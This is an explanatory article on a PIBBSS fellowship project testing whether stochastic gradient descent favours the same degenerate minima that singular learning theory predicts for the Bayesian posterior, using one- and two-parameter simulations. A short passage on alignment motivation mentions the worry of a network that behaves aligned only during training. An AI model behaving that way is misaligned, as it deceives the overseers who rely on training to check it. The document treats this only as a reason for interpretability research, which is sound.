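# Guillaume Corlouer's PIBBSS project on stochastic gradient descent and singular learning theory

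## The fellowship project and the theory it tested

In the summer of 2023 Guillaume Corlouer, a researcher with a background in physics, mathematics and computational neuroscience, asked whether two ways of learning from data, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Bayesian updating, end up favouring the same parameters. Engineers train neural networks with SGD, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters in whichever direction reduces the error on a small random batch of data. Singular learning theory (SLT), which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, predicts which parameters Bayesian updating will favour as data accumulate.

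The question matters because some AI safety researchers want to use SLT to understand networks trained with SGD. Corlouer worked on it as a fellow of PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), an organisation that brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety. He later wrote up the results with Nicolas Macé of the Center on Long-Term Risk in *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* (2024), which describes simulations of models with one or two parameters. In these simulations, SGD sometimes ended up where the theory predicts and sometimes got stuck on the way.

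### SGD and the Bayesian posterior

A neural network computes an output f(w, x) from an input x, where w denotes the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Corlouer and Macé measure the error on one example as ½(y − f(w, x))², where y is the correct output. The expected loss, L(w), is the average of this error over the data distribution. L can be pictured as a landscape, with a horizontal axis for each parameter and the loss as the height. The post also calls L the potential, a term from physics.

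Nobody who trains a network can compute L(w) exactly, since that would take unlimited data. SGD makes do with a batch b of a few examples, and at each step t it changes the parameters by the rule

w(t+1) = w(t) − η ∇L_b(w(t))

Here ∇L_b is the gradient of the average loss on the batch, a vector that points up the steepest slope, and the learning rate η scales the step. The batch gradient differs from the gradient of the expected loss by the batch noise, which changes from batch to batch and averages to zero. Every step therefore has a downhill part and a random part, so two runs from the same starting point can finish in different places. SGD produces a distribution over parameters, which one can estimate by running it thousands of times.

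Bayesian updating starts from a prior φ(w), a probability distribution over parameters before any data arrive, and multiplies it by the likelihood of the data under each w. Rescaling the product so that the probabilities add up to one gives the Bayesian posterior. Unlike stochastic gradient descent, this procedure has no steps or learning rate. In Corlouer's models, the targets contain normally distributed random error with variance one, so half the squared error is the negative log-likelihood, up to a constant. After n examples with average loss L_n(w), the posterior is then proportional to φ(w) exp(−n L_n(w)). Parameters with a high loss lose probability exponentially fast as n grows.

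To compare SGD with Bayesian inference, Corlouer and Macé treated the distribution of SGD's random starting points as the prior and the loss over all the batches so far as the negative log-likelihood. They could then plot where many SGD runs had ended up and compare the plot with the posterior. Mandt and colleagues had derived an approximate match between SGD and Bayesian inference in 2017, but under restrictive assumptions, and Corlouer and Macé wanted to know what happens when minima are degenerate.

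The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. At a critical point, where the gradient is zero, a direction with zero curvature is called degenerate. Such directions arise when parameters interact, as in the model f = w₁w₂x, which multiplies its input by two numbers. Doubling w₁ and halving w₂ leaves every output unchanged, so the best settings form a curve along which the loss is flat. Large networks have many such directions. Around their critical points, the curvatures cluster near zero, with a long tail of large positive values and a short tail of negative ones.

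The textbook theory of Bayesian statistics for large samples assumes that none of this happens, and that the posterior settles into a bell shape around one best point. SLT does not make this assumption. Pepin Lehalleur (2024), in *Singular learning theory*, calls it an application of singularity theory to Bayesian statistics. Singularity theory is the geometry of points where a curve or surface crosses itself or comes to a cusp.

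### The learning coefficient

Zero curvature is a coarse label. The losses w⁴ and w⁶ both have a second derivative of zero at w = 0, yet w⁶ is clearly the flatter of the two. SLT grades degeneracy by volume. Let V(ε) be the volume of the set of parameters whose loss lies within ε of the minimum. As the tolerance ε shrinks towards zero,

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the positive integer m is the multiplicity. A lower λ means a more degenerate minimum, because the volume of near-optimal parameters shrinks more slowly as the tolerance tightens.

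Numbers make the law concrete. With ε = 0.0001, the loss w² stays within tolerance from −0.01 to 0.01, a width of 0.02. The loss w⁴ stays within it from −0.1 to 0.1, a width of 0.2. Now tighten ε to 0.00000001. The width for w² drops to 0.0002, a hundredth of what it was, while the width for w⁴ drops only to 0.02, a tenth. The tolerance fell by a factor of ten thousand, whose square root is a hundred and whose fourth root is ten, so λ is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. In general the loss w^(2k) has λ = 1/(2k). (Corlouer and Macé drop the half and write 1/k, which changes no ranking.)

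With more parameters, λ depends on how they combine in the loss. If the loss near a minimum looks like a product, w₁^(2k₁) w₂^(2k₂), then λ is the smaller of 1/(2k₁) and 1/(2k₂). If it looks like a sum of squares over d parameters, a bowl with no flat direction, then the near-optimal set is a ball of radius √ε and λ is d/2, the highest value it can take.

The multiplicity m matters when two minima have the same λ. Suppose the parameters of the model w₁w₂x must lie between −1 and 1 and the correct output is always zero. Leaving out a constant factor, the loss is w₁²w₂², which has λ = 1/2 and m = 2. Its near-optimal set is a cross along both axes, with an area of about 0.22 at ε = 0.0001. The loss w₁² also has λ = 1/2, but it has m = 1, and its near-optimal set is a single strip with an area of 0.04 at the same ε. Multiplicity has a weaker effect than λ. When ε falls to 0.00000001, the cross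 goes from 5.6 times as large as the strip to about 10 times as large, while the advantage of w⁴ over w², which differ in λ, grows from 10 times to 100.

### Free energy

The volume law leads almost directly to SLT's prediction about the posterior. A region's unnormalized posterior weight is the integral of φ(w) exp(−n L_n(w)) over that region. The free energy is minus the logarithm of this weight, so regions with lower free energy have higher posterior probability.

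A rough calculation gives its size. Let w* be the best point in the region. The exponential factor is negligible wherever the loss exceeds the loss at w* by much more than 1/n, so the integral is about exp(−n L_n(w*)) times the volume V(1/n). Putting ε = 1/n into the volume law and taking minus the logarithm gives

F ≈ n L_n(w*) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n

The remaining terms stay bounded as n grows. The calculation gives a term for how badly the best point fits the data, a penalty for how hard that point is to find, and a small correction. Watanabe's theory makes this rigorous, with heavy use of algebraic geometry.

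If two minima fit equally well, their loss terms cancel, and the one with lower λ has lower free energy. The posterior weight of a minimum shaped like w⁴, relative to one shaped like w², grows as n^(1/4), so the odds favoring it are about 10 to 1 with ten thousand examples and about 100 to 1 with a hundred million. In the limit, all the probability goes to the more degenerate minimum. If the two minima also have the same λ, the posterior favors the one with higher m, but this preference grows even more slowly. Corlouer set out to compare this prediction with SGD.

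The ranking by λ is a prediction about the limit of infinite data, and the constants it leaves out can be large. If w² is replaced with the gentler bowl 0.0001w², λ is still 1/2, but at a tolerance of 0.0001 the bowl has a near-optimal width of 2, ten times that of w⁴. The widths become equal only at ε = 0.00000001, which corresponds to roughly a hundred million examples. Up to that point a Bayesian learner would favour the less degenerate minimum. SGD can therefore disagree with the ranking by λ and still agree with the posterior at the same sample size, so a fair test has to look at the posterior itself.

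When the minima do not fit equally well, the one with more posterior weight can change as the amount of data grows, because the loss term grows in proportion to n and the penalty only as its logarithm. Suppose the w⁴ minimum has a loss 0.001 higher than the w² minimum. Ignoring constants, the more degenerate w⁴ minimum has more posterior weight until about 1,900 examples, after which the w² minimum has more. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, compares this switch to a first-order phase transition in physics, with the bulk of the posterior jumping from one region to another.

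The learning coefficient λ also affects how well a model does on new data. In SLT, it replaces the parameter count used in classical theory, and if two minima have the same loss, the one with lower λ has lower Bayesian generalisation error. Networks with a billion parameters often don't overfit badly, although classical theory suggests they should because it predicts an extra error that grows with the number of parameters.

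### Why alignment researchers cared

Hoogland, who works on applying SLT to AI safety, points out that two networks can behave identically on their training data but differently once deployed. The worrying case is a network that behaves like an aligned one only during training. The training loss can't distinguish such networks, but a measure of the loss's geometry might, if the networks differ in internal structure and that structure affects the geometry.

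Developmental interpretability, the research programme built on this hope, aims to follow how a network's internal structures form, stage by stage, during training. PIBBSS traces the programme's origin to Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a PIBBSS adviser, who brought the mathematician Daniel Murfet into the field. By the time of the 2024 post, there were some encouraging results. In a toy model of superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions, the learning coefficient helped researchers identify changes in how the network arranged those features. In a two-layer transformer, plateaus in the learning coefficient marked the boundaries between stages of training.

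SLT is a theory of the posterior, but no one trains a large network by computing a posterior. The strategy is to model SGD as an idealised Bayesian process, derive predictions and test them on networks trained with SGD. Hoogland acknowledges that this leaves a gap. Liam Carroll, who has written an introduction to SLT, told a sceptical reader that the role of singularities in Bayesian generalisation was proven, but that their relation to SGD "is certainly an open question".

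How much the gap matters depends on how λ is used. The learning coefficient is a property of a point in the landscape, however the parameters got there. A researcher can therefore estimate it along an SGD run and find that it tracks something useful, as in the transformer experiment, even if SGD doesn't tend toward low values. But the free energy formula is supposed to explain why training settles on one solution over another and predict when it will switch. For that, SGD has to behave something like the posterior.

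There were reasons to expect SGD to sample as the Bayesian posterior does. Various experiments had found that SGD favours flat basins, which tend to generalise better, and under some approximations from physics SGD becomes a Bayesian sampler. But the posterior gives weight to two basins regardless of what lies between them, while SGD must move from one to the other in small steps, each of which depends only on the local slope and the random choice of batch. Finding out what SGD does therefore required studying cases simple enough to observe it clearly.

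### The fellowship and its outputs

The project suited PIBBSS, whose summer fellowship pairs researchers from fields that study intelligent behaviour in nature and society, mostly late doctoral students and postdocs, with mentors from AI alignment. *Retrospective*, by the organisers Nora Ammann and Dušan Nešić (2024), describes the second fellowship, which ran from June to September 2023 with 18 fellows and 11 mentors. Fellows joined reading groups on AI risk, worked remotely for the first half and then spent six weeks in a shared office in Prague. Each submitted reports at the start, middle and end, setting out a goal, a plan, the ways the project might fail and the progress so far. The summer ended with an online symposium that drew about 170 visitors.

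Corlouer's training suited the subject well, because SLT takes its main tools from algebraic geometry and its vocabulary from statistical physics. According to Corlouer's published curriculum vitae, Corlouer took a master's degree in theoretical physics in Paris, then another in arithmetic and geometry, and then did nearly two years of doctoral research in algebraic geometry and representation theory at Paris-Saclay University. Corlouer later moved to the University of Sussex for a doctorate in informatics, with a thesis on how information flows between regions of the human cortex during visual perception. The experiments needed little of SLT's advanced mathematics, because Corlouer chose models whose degeneracy one can read off a polynomial.

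The fellowship produced a report titled "Exploring stochastic gradient descent on singular model". Its abstract, which Ammann and Nešić quote, already contains the main finding that SGD and SLT agree when SGD escapes from a regular region to a singular one, but "appear to be in tension" when SGD seems to get stuck in a singular region. Corlouer presented the work in a half-hour slot at the symposium on 21 September 2023. The programme from PIBBSS (2023) lists the talk as "The role of model degeneracy in the dynamics of SGD", while the curriculum vitae has "on the dynamics" instead of "in the dynamics".

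The project continued after the fellowship. Rory Greig funded part of the work in the last quarter of 2023, and Corlouer was a PIBBSS research affiliate from January to July 2024. The affiliateship was a new scheme, with an initial term of six months, meant to support research that needed more than a summer. Its call for applicants listed SLT among the interpretability work PIBBSS had already supported. During the affiliateship, Corlouer worked on a separate paper about lying in language models and on finishing the SGD study. On 16 June 2024 he published the post on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical research on AI safety. It added an algebraic account of why SGD gets stuck, a subject Corlouer returned to with other co-authors in a 2026 paper.

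It is unclear who mentored the project, if anyone did. The retrospective, the post and the curriculum vitae don't name a mentor for Corlouer. PIBBSS paired most fellows with a mentor but let a handful work without one when the organisers were confident in both the idea and the fellow's independence. The post's acknowledgements list Edmund Lau, a collaborator of Murfet's who had worked on measuring the local learning coefficient, for feedback and suggestions on the experiments, and Lucas Teixeira of PIBBSS for research management. The post also mentions discussions with Nischal Mainali, another 2023 fellow, who was applying geometric methods from neuroscience to language models.

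## Simulations with one and two parameters

Corlouer and Macé kept their data very simple, so that any difficulty would come from the parameters. Their models have the form f(w, x) = Q(w)x, where Q is a polynomial in one or two parameters and the input x is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one. The target y is pure label noise, drawn from the same distribution independently of x, so the best a model can do is always output zero. The expected loss is L(w) = Q(w)²/2 plus a constant, and every w with Q(w) = 0 is a minimum. These minima all give the same predictions, so they fit any dataset equally well, and for large samples the way the posterior divides its weight among them depends mainly on λ and m.

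On a batch of B examples the gradient is

∇L_b(w) = −∇Q(w) × (1/B) Σ xᵢ(yᵢ − Q(w)xᵢ)

The average on the right is a single number, so the factor ∇Q(w) determines the line along which the parameters can move. If ∇Q(w) is zero, they can't move, whatever the batch. Twenty points of pure noise usually have a slight slope by chance, about 0.2 above or below zero, and each step of SGD pushes Q(w) toward the slope of the current batch.

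Corlouer and Macé visually compared the end points of their SGD runs with the posterior at various sample sizes n. This is enough to see which minimum is favoured, but not to judge the exact shapes of the distributions. With a constant learning rate η, SGD never settles completely at an ordinary minimum. According to *Stochastic Gradient Descent Distribution versus Posterior*, a worked tutorial on the result by Mandt and colleagues, SGD with batch size B spreads out about as widely as the posterior does with n = 2B/η examples. For η = 0.01 and B = 20 that is 4,000 examples, however long SGD runs. The posterior keeps narrowing as n grows, so some difference in shape was to be expected even where SGD and the posterior favoured the same minimum.

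The table lists the four models. The fourth column shows how fast the posterior's preference for the more degenerate minimum grows with n. The post gives the polynomials and the SGD results, and the other entries follow from the polynomials.

| Q(w) | Less degenerate minimum | More degenerate minimum | Growth of posterior preference | What SGD did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (w + w₀)(w − w₀)² | −w₀: λ = 1/2, m = 1 | w₀: λ = 1/4, m = 1 | n^(1/4) | Nearly all runs ended at w₀ |
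| (w − w₀)³(w + w₀)² | −w₀: λ = 1/4, m = 1 | w₀: λ = 1/6, m = 1 | n^(1/12) | No run left −w₀ |
| (w₁² + w₂²)w₁ | line w₁ = 0: λ = 1/2, m = 1 | origin: λ = 1/3, m = 1 | n^(1/6) | Runs drifted along the line toward the origin |
| (w₁² + w₂²)w₁² | line w₁ = 0: λ = 1/4, m = 1 | origin: λ = 1/4, m = 2 | log n | Runs stayed where they met the line |

### Leaving a sharp minimum

The model Q = (w + w₀)(w − w₀)² has an ordinary, sharply curved minimum at −w₀ and a degenerate one at w₀, with a hump between them. Corlouer and Macé set w₀ = 1.8, η = 0.01 and B = 20 and started 10,000 runs at points evenly spaced between the two minima. The top of the hump is at −w₀/3, so about a third of the runs began on the sharp side. Within 500 steps almost all of these had crossed to the degenerate minimum, and the fraction still on the sharp side fell exponentially.

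The posterior also favours the degenerate minimum. With a flat prior and 10,000 examples, the number a run sees in 500 steps, the odds are about 59 to 1.

Corlouer and Macé then varied η, w₀ and the batch size. Runs escaped only when η was above about 0.007 and w₀ was above about 1.6. Raising w₀ moves the minima apart and makes the one at −w₀ sharper. Batch size had only a small effect.

This sweep makes the agreement with SLT look less impressive. The posterior is the same whether η is 0.01 or 0.005, but at 0.005 the runs stay at the sharp minimum. SGD also stays there when w₀ is lowered to 1.5, even though the posterior odds after 10,000 examples are still about 45 to 1 against it. Whether SGD ends up where the posterior concentrates therefore depends on settings that have little or no effect on the posterior.

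### Rare batches or oversized steps

Corlouer and Macé attribute the escapes to rare batches that push a run far from the sharp minimum. The slope there is steep, so the next step is large and has a fair chance of clearing the hump. If such events are independent, the number of runs still near the sharp minimum decays exponentially, as it did in the simulations. But any process with a constant chance of escape per step produces the same curve.

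Corlouer and Macé also noticed that, oddly, raising w₀ made escape easier even though it makes the hump higher. The hump doubles in height between w₀ = 1.6 and w₀ = 1.8, which should make escape much harder in the usual theory of noise-driven escape. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) applies a classical law from physics to SGD, by which the escape time grows exponentially with the height of the barrier relative to the noise. Larger batches mean less noise, so batch size should matter a great deal too. Corlouer and Macé found its weak effect unsurprising because the noise shrinks only as the square root of the batch size B. The noise does shrink at that rate, but in this theory the escape time depends exponentially on B.

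Another explanation is that the steps were too big. The following calculation uses the post's settings but is not in the post. Near a minimum with curvature h, each step of plain gradient descent, which uses the exact gradient and has no batch noise, multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηh. The distance shrinks if ηh is less than 2, but if ηh is greater than 2, each step overshoots and lands further away on the other side. The curvature at −w₀ is (2w₀)⁴, which is 168 for w₀ = 1.8, so ηh is 1.68 and plain gradient descent can settle there.

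That assumes a loss of Q²/2. The post defines the batch loss with the factor of one half, but its formula for the batch gradient has an extra factor of 2, which would be correct for a loss without the half. If the code used that formula, every step was twice as long. The curvature is then 336 and ηh is 3.36, well past the limit, so no run could have settled at the sharp minimum even with exact gradients.

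The thresholds from the sweep point the same way, assuming that each sweep kept the other settings at the values used in the main experiment:

| | Reported threshold for escape | Stability limit without the half | Stability limit with the half |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₀, at η = 0.01 | about 1.6 | 1.58 | 1.88 |
| η, at w₀ = 1.8 | about 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.012 |

With the half included, ηh would be 1.05 and 1.18 at the two reported thresholds. When ηh is 1, the average step lands at the bottom of a quadratic bowl, so these settings would be among the most stable, and it would be strange for escapes to begin there.

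In *Stochastic learning flow*, Schmid and Murray (2026) show that plain gradient descent on a one-parameter loss settles in a sharp minimum when the learning rate is small but leaves it for a broader one when the learning rate is larger, even without batch noise.

The weak effect of batch size also fits. Mulayoff and Michaeli (2023), in *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD*, derived a formula for how far random batches lower the stability limit. In this model, the formula gives a limit on ηh of about 1.82 for batches of 20 and 1.96 for batches of 100, so a fivefold change in batch size barely moves it. They also found that in small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, SGD with batches of 32 or more was almost as stable as plain gradient descent.

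Oversized steps probably don't fully explain the escapes, though. When ηh is only a little above 2, plain gradient descent on this loss bounces inside the sharp basin without getting out. The bounces reach the top of the hump only once ηh passes about 3.35. For w₀ just above 1.6, runs would still have needed variation between batches to escape. That variation could be enough, because the curvature of the loss on a batch of 20 typically differs from the average by about a third, and a few steep batches in a row make the bounces much larger.

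The rare-batch explanation is also still possible. If the code included the half, a run that moves about 0.5 from the sharp minimum, on the side away from the hump, will clear the hump on the next average step. The typical deviation is about 0.06, but variation in curvature between batches makes large deviations much more common than they would be under a bell curve. Checking the code would show which convention Corlouer and Macé used. Repeating the experiment with exact gradients would show how much the batches contributed.

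The answer affects what we can conclude about SLT from the experiment. Step-size instability depends on the second derivative, while λ depends on how the volume of near-optimal parameters scales. In this model the two happen to favour the same minimum, but they can differ. Runs would stay indefinitely at a non-degenerate minimum with gentle curvature, even though with enough data the posterior would concentrate around a degenerate one instead.

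### Two degenerate minima

With Q = (w − w₀)³(w + w₀)², both minima are degenerate. The loss is proportional to (w − w₀)⁶(w + w₀)⁴, so the flatter minimum is at w₀, and the posterior eventually concentrates there. None of Corlouer and Macé's SGD runs that started in the basin of −w₀ left it before the simulation ended, even with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next.

More runs ended at w₀ than at −w₀, but only because more of them began on that side of the hump. The top of the hump is at −w₀/5, so if the starting points are spread evenly between the minima, 60% of them are on the flatter side. Each run followed the slope down to the minimum on its side, whereas the posterior shifts its weight from one minimum to the other as data accumulate. The shift is very slow here, because doubling the odds takes about 4,000 times as much data.

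The stability calculation predicts this lack of escapes. The curvature at −w₀ is zero, so a run that has come close to it is far from the limit at η = 0.01. The noise also fades, because ∇Q is zero at the minimum and small nearby.

It is weaker evidence that degeneracy itself keeps runs at a minimum. In the sweep, runs also stayed at ordinary minima once w₀ was below 1.6. When the noise is mild, escape from any kind of basin can take extremely long, so an experiment of limited length will usually record no escapes. *Convergence, Sticking and Escape* (2025) notes that SGD with normally distributed noise takes exponentially long to leave the basin of any local minimum. Separating the effect of degeneracy from that of the hump requires a landscape with no hump.

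### A valley that leads to the origin

The models with two parameters have no hump to cross. For Q = (w₁² + w₂²)w₁, every point on the line w₁ = 0 is a minimum, so the line forms the floor of a valley. Away from the origin, the loss near the line is proportional to w₁², which gives λ = 1/2. The loss is flatter at the origin, and in polar coordinates it is proportional to r⁶cos²θ. The condition r⁶ < ε defines a disc with area proportional to ε^(1/3). As ε decreases, this area shrinks more slowly than that of the strip along the line, so λ = 1/3 at the origin.

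SLT therefore predicts that the posterior will first spread along the valley and then gather at the origin. With a flat prior and 5,000 examples, its density along the line is already about 14 times as high at the origin as at a distance of 1.

Corlouer and Macé ran SGD 1,000 times for 5,000 steps. Runs that reached the line kept moving slowly toward the origin, even though the expected loss is flat along the line. On the line, ∇Q is (w₂², 0), so each batch pushes the parameters sideways off the line. There, the loss slopes slightly down toward the origin, because the valley gets wider in that direction. The run then returns to the line slightly closer to the origin, and the next batch pushes it off again.

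The sideways knocks become smaller as a run gets closer to the origin. The runs moved toward the origin, but none reached it in 5,000 steps, and the final distribution was visibly different from the posterior. Corlouer and Macé conjecture that the two distributions would coincide in the limit of infinite time, with both concentrated at the origin.

### A valley that is flat in both directions

Changing the last factor to w₁² gives Q = (w₁² + w₂²)w₁². The line w₁ = 0 is still a line of minima, but the loss near it grows as w₁⁴, so the curvature is zero across the valley as well as along it. With η = 0.01 and B = 20, the runs no longer drifted. They came down to the line and seemed to stop there, at a constant distance from the origin. After 5,000 steps they were still spread along the whole line, while the posterior was more concentrated around the origin.

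Corlouer and Macé treat this as a clear case of SGD getting stuck at a less degenerate minimum. In their post, they write that the origin has a higher learning coefficient than the rest of the line. They presumably meant lower, since by their definition a more degenerate point has a lower coefficient, but the coefficients are equal. Near the line, away from the origin, the loss is proportional to w₁⁴, which gives λ = 1/4. At the origin it is proportional to r⁸cos⁴θ, and the factors r⁸ and cos⁴θ each give 1/4. This tie raises the multiplicity to 2, which is all that distinguishes the origin from the rest of the line.

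The posterior's preference for the origin therefore grows only as the logarithm of n. Suppose the prior is flat and w₂ lies between −1 and 1. With 5,000 examples, about 64% of the posterior is on the inner half of the line, compared with 50% if it were spread evenly. With 500 million examples, the figure is still only about 79%. SGD and the posterior do disagree, but under the theory much of the probability should still be spread along the line at any realistic sample size, so the post's contrast between a posterior that gathers at the origin and SGD runs that don't is weaker than it sounds.

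The starting point matters here too, because a run that starts exactly on the line can't move. No simulation is needed to show this. Both components of ∇Q are zero on the line, so the gradient is zero for every batch, however noisy. *Stochastic Collapse* (2023), a study of how SGD simplifies networks, uses the term "invariant sets" for regions like this, which SGD leaves unchanged.

According to the caption of the post's main plot for this model, the runs started on the line. If so, the plot shows only that they stayed where they started. The informative runs are those that start elsewhere, and the post tracks their distance from the origin over time, using a version of SGD with momentum. These runs approached the line and then stopped making visible progress toward the origin. Corlouer and Macé allow that runs slightly off the line might eventually reach the origin, but they think this is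 unlikely in any practical number of steps.

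## Why SGD stops in flat directions

Corlouer and Macé explain the stuck runs with a formula for the batch noise. At a minimum of the loss, the noise is strong in directions where the loss is curved and absent in directions where it is flat, so nothing moves a run along a flat direction.

### Training as a particle in a fluid

A small particle in a fluid drifts toward lower potential energy while molecules knock it about at random. If the loss plays the part of the energy and the parameters play the part of the particle's position, the same picture describes training. Langevin dynamics, in the version without inertia, moves the parameters by

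dw = −∇L(w) dt + √(2T) dW

Here dW is a random kick, equally strong in every direction and at every point, and the temperature T sets the strength of the kicks.

After enough time, the particle's position follows the Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability of w is proportional to exp(−L(w)/T). With T = 1/n and a flat prior, this has the same form as the Bayesian posterior after n examples, so more data corresponds to a lower temperature. A network whose training followed Langevin dynamics would eventually end up where SLT predicts, but this may take a very long time when T is low and there is a barrier to cross.

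SGD also combines a downhill push with random kicks. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) gives conditions under which the resemblance is close enough to be useful. The paper assumes that the noise is normally distributed with the same covariance everywhere the run goes, that the steps are small enough to treat time as continuous, and that the loss is quadratic with positive curvature in every direction. Under these assumptions, SGD with a constant learning rate settles into a bell-shaped distribution around the minimum, and the paper derives the learning rate that brings this distribution closest to the posterior.

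The match between SGD and the posterior is usually only approximate, even in a bowl. If the noise covariance is the Hessian divided by B, SGD spreads equally far in every direction, with variance η/(2B). The posterior's variance in a direction with curvature h is 1/(nh), so it is narrower where the curvature is higher. The two agree when n = 2B/(ηh). The earlier figure of 4,000 examples therefore applies only to a curvature of 1, and a single learning rate can't match several curvatures at once. Mandt and colleagues get an exact match by rescaling the steps with the inverse of the noise covariance, which requires some noise in every direction.

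At a degenerate minimum, the main problems are that the loss lacks positive curvature in some directions and that, in Corlouer and Macé's models, the noise varies from place to place and is absent in some directions. The shape of the noise is less of a problem, since an average over 20 examples is already close to a bell curve. Small steps are also a reasonable assumption where the loss is nearly flat.

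### Deriving the noise

Let v_x and v_y be the variances of the inputs and targets, both equal to 1 in the simulations. The gradient from one example is

(Q(w)x² − xy) ∇Q(w)

Only the bracket is random. Its mean is v_x Q, because x and y are independent with mean zero. For normally distributed inputs, x² has variance 2v_x², so the first term contributes 2v_x²Q² to the variance of the bracket. The second term contributes v_x v_y, and the covariance between the terms is zero. Averaging over a batch divides the total by B, and multiplying by the vector ∇Q turns it into a covariance matrix:

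Σ = (1/B) v_x (v_y + 2v_x Q²) ∇Q∇Qᵀ

The entry of ∇Q∇Qᵀ in row i and column j is the product of the slopes of Q in directions i and j. Differentiating the expected loss v_x Q²/2 twice gives the Hessian:

H = v_x (∇Q∇Qᵀ + Q∇²Q)

At a minimum Q is zero, so the last term drops out and Σ = (v_y/B) H. A direction with no curvature therefore has no noise. The average gradient is also zero at a minimum, so no batch can move the parameters in that direction.

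A similar relation appears in real networks. In *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics*, Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020) argued that the noise covariance near a minimum is about H/B, the Hessian divided by the batch size, and checked this on a three-layer network that classifies handwritten digits. For trained networks, the correlation between the covariance and the Hessian reached 0.999. But they plotted only Hessian entries between 0.0001 and 0.5, so this is better evidence about curved directions than about flat ones.

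The formula also implies that without label noise (v_y = 0), Σ would vanish at every minimum, however sharp, and a run that reached zero loss would stop there. In *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024) consider such perfect fits irrelevant to large language models, because there is far more training text than the models could fit exactly.

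### Where the link to the Hessian breaks

Corlouer and Macé claim that Σ equals H at the minimum and, in their appendix, that Σ is also proportional to H near it. The proportionality holds for Q = w^k in one dimension, where both terms in the Hessian scale as w^(2k−2) and the ratio of (Q′)² to H (with v_x = 1) is k/(2k−1). The ratio is 1 for an ordinary minimum (k = 1), 2/3 for k = 2 and 3/5 for k = 3, so the constant of proportionality changes with the degree of degeneracy.

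With two parameters, the claim fails in general. The appendix assumes the form Q = w₁^k₁ w₂^k₂, for which the term Q∇²Q is as large as ∇Q∇Qᵀ but has entries in different proportions. Dividing ∇Q∇Qᵀ by H entry by entry gives k₁/(2k₁−1) and k₂/(2k₂−1) on the diagonal and 1/2 off the diagonal. The diagonal ratios are always above 1/2, so ∇Q∇Qᵀ and H are never exactly proportional away from the minima.

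For Q = w₁w₂ at the point (0.1, 0.1), the Hessian has curvature 0.03 in the direction (1, 1) and −0.01 in the direction (1, −1). The noise is zero in the second direction, although the loss curves there. This mismatch between the Hessian and the noise covariance matters less near a point where only one factor is zero, because a single entry then dominates both matrices. It persists arbitrarily close to the origin, where both factors are zero, and crossings like this are often the points of special interest in SLT.

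The product form is also a restriction. Algebraic geometers can change coordinates to bring more complicated polynomials into this form, but the post leaves this step out for simplicity. The change preserves λ, but SGD would take different steps in the new coordinates.

None of this helps a stuck run move. The stickiness follows from the formula for Σ alone, or more simply from the fact that every batch gradient is a multiple of ∇Q. Both the average gradient and the noise in a direction u contain the factor u·∇Q. If that factor is zero, a run can't move along u, and if it is small, the run moves slowly, regardless of the Hessian nearby.

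The noise also doesn't match the curvature at the top of the hump in the first simulation. ∇Q is zero there but Q is not, so the noise vanishes although the curvature is about −50. In a continuous-time model with this noise, a run would slow down as it approached the top and never cross it. The real runs crossed because SGD moves in jumps, which fits the earlier suspicion that step size mattered.

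It also means that sharpness can't explain the odd finding that raising w₀ made escape easier. In the escape-time formula of Xie and colleagues, a sharper minimum is easier to leave if the barrier stays the same. But they assume that the noise at the barrier matches the size of the curvature there, and here that noise is zero. Even if the formula applied, it would predict slower escape as w₀ rises, because the barrier grows as w₀⁶ and the curvature only as w₀⁴.

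### How fast a run drifts along the valley

In the valley model Q = (w₁² + w₂²)w₁, the runs zigzagged toward the origin. Corlouer and Macé don't estimate the speed of that zigzag, but one can calculate it from the noise formula.

Near the line w₁ = 0 and away from the origin, Q is about w₂²w₁. The curvature across the valley is w₂⁴ and the noise in that direction has variance w₂⁴/B. Each step therefore shrinks w₁ by a factor of 1 − ηw₂⁴ and adds a random kick with variance η²w₂⁴/B. If V is the variance of w₁, the shrinking removes about 2ηw₂⁴V per step. This balances the kicks when

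V = η/(2B) = 0.00025

for η = 0.01 and B = 20. A run typically sits about 0.016 from the line, regardless of w₂.

At that distance, the loss has a slope of 2w₂³w₁² in the w₂ direction. Replacing w₁² with its average V and multiplying by the learning rate gives the average change in w₂ per step:

−η²w₂³/B

At w₂ = 1, the drift is 0.000005 per step, or about 0.025 over 5,000 steps. A run that starts at w₂ = 2 falls to about 1.8 in the same number of steps. The drift weakens quickly as w₂ falls, so going from 1 to 0.5 takes about 300,000 steps and going from 1 to 0.1 takes about ten million. It is therefore unsurprising that the final distribution looked different from the posterior. If the code used the gradient formula with the extra factor of 2, the drift would be about four times as fast but still slow.

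Corlouer and Macé's plots of distance from the origin used momentum, which speeds up the drift. A momentum coefficient of 0.9, a common choice, raises both the variance V and the effective learning rate about tenfold. The drift is then a hundred times as fast, and a run goes from w₂ = 1 to about 0.4 in 5,000 steps.

The same thing happens in much more general settings. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) describes how fast random motion across a valley produces a slow, steady drift along its floor, at a speed of order η². With label noise, the drift lowers the sum of the curvatures. In this model that sum is w₂⁴, so the drift points toward the origin. The theory requires the loss to curve in every direction across the valley. That is true here away from the origin, but not in the model in which the runs stopped.

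The physicists Yang, Tang and Tu (2022) also studied almost the same valley in *Stochastic gradient descent introduces an effective landscape-dependent regularization favoring flat solutions*. Their loss was ½λ(x)y², where λ(x) is the curvature across the valley at position x, not the learning coefficient. They solved the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how a cloud of randomly moving particles spreads. When the noise is stronger across the valley than along it, the cloud concentrates more in the flatter parts than a Boltzmann distribution would. With noise closer to that of SGD, they also found that probability keeps circulating around the final solution, which does not happen at equilibrium in a Boltzmann distribution.

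So "sticky" needs a qualification. No single batch can move a run along the valley floor, but many batches together can.

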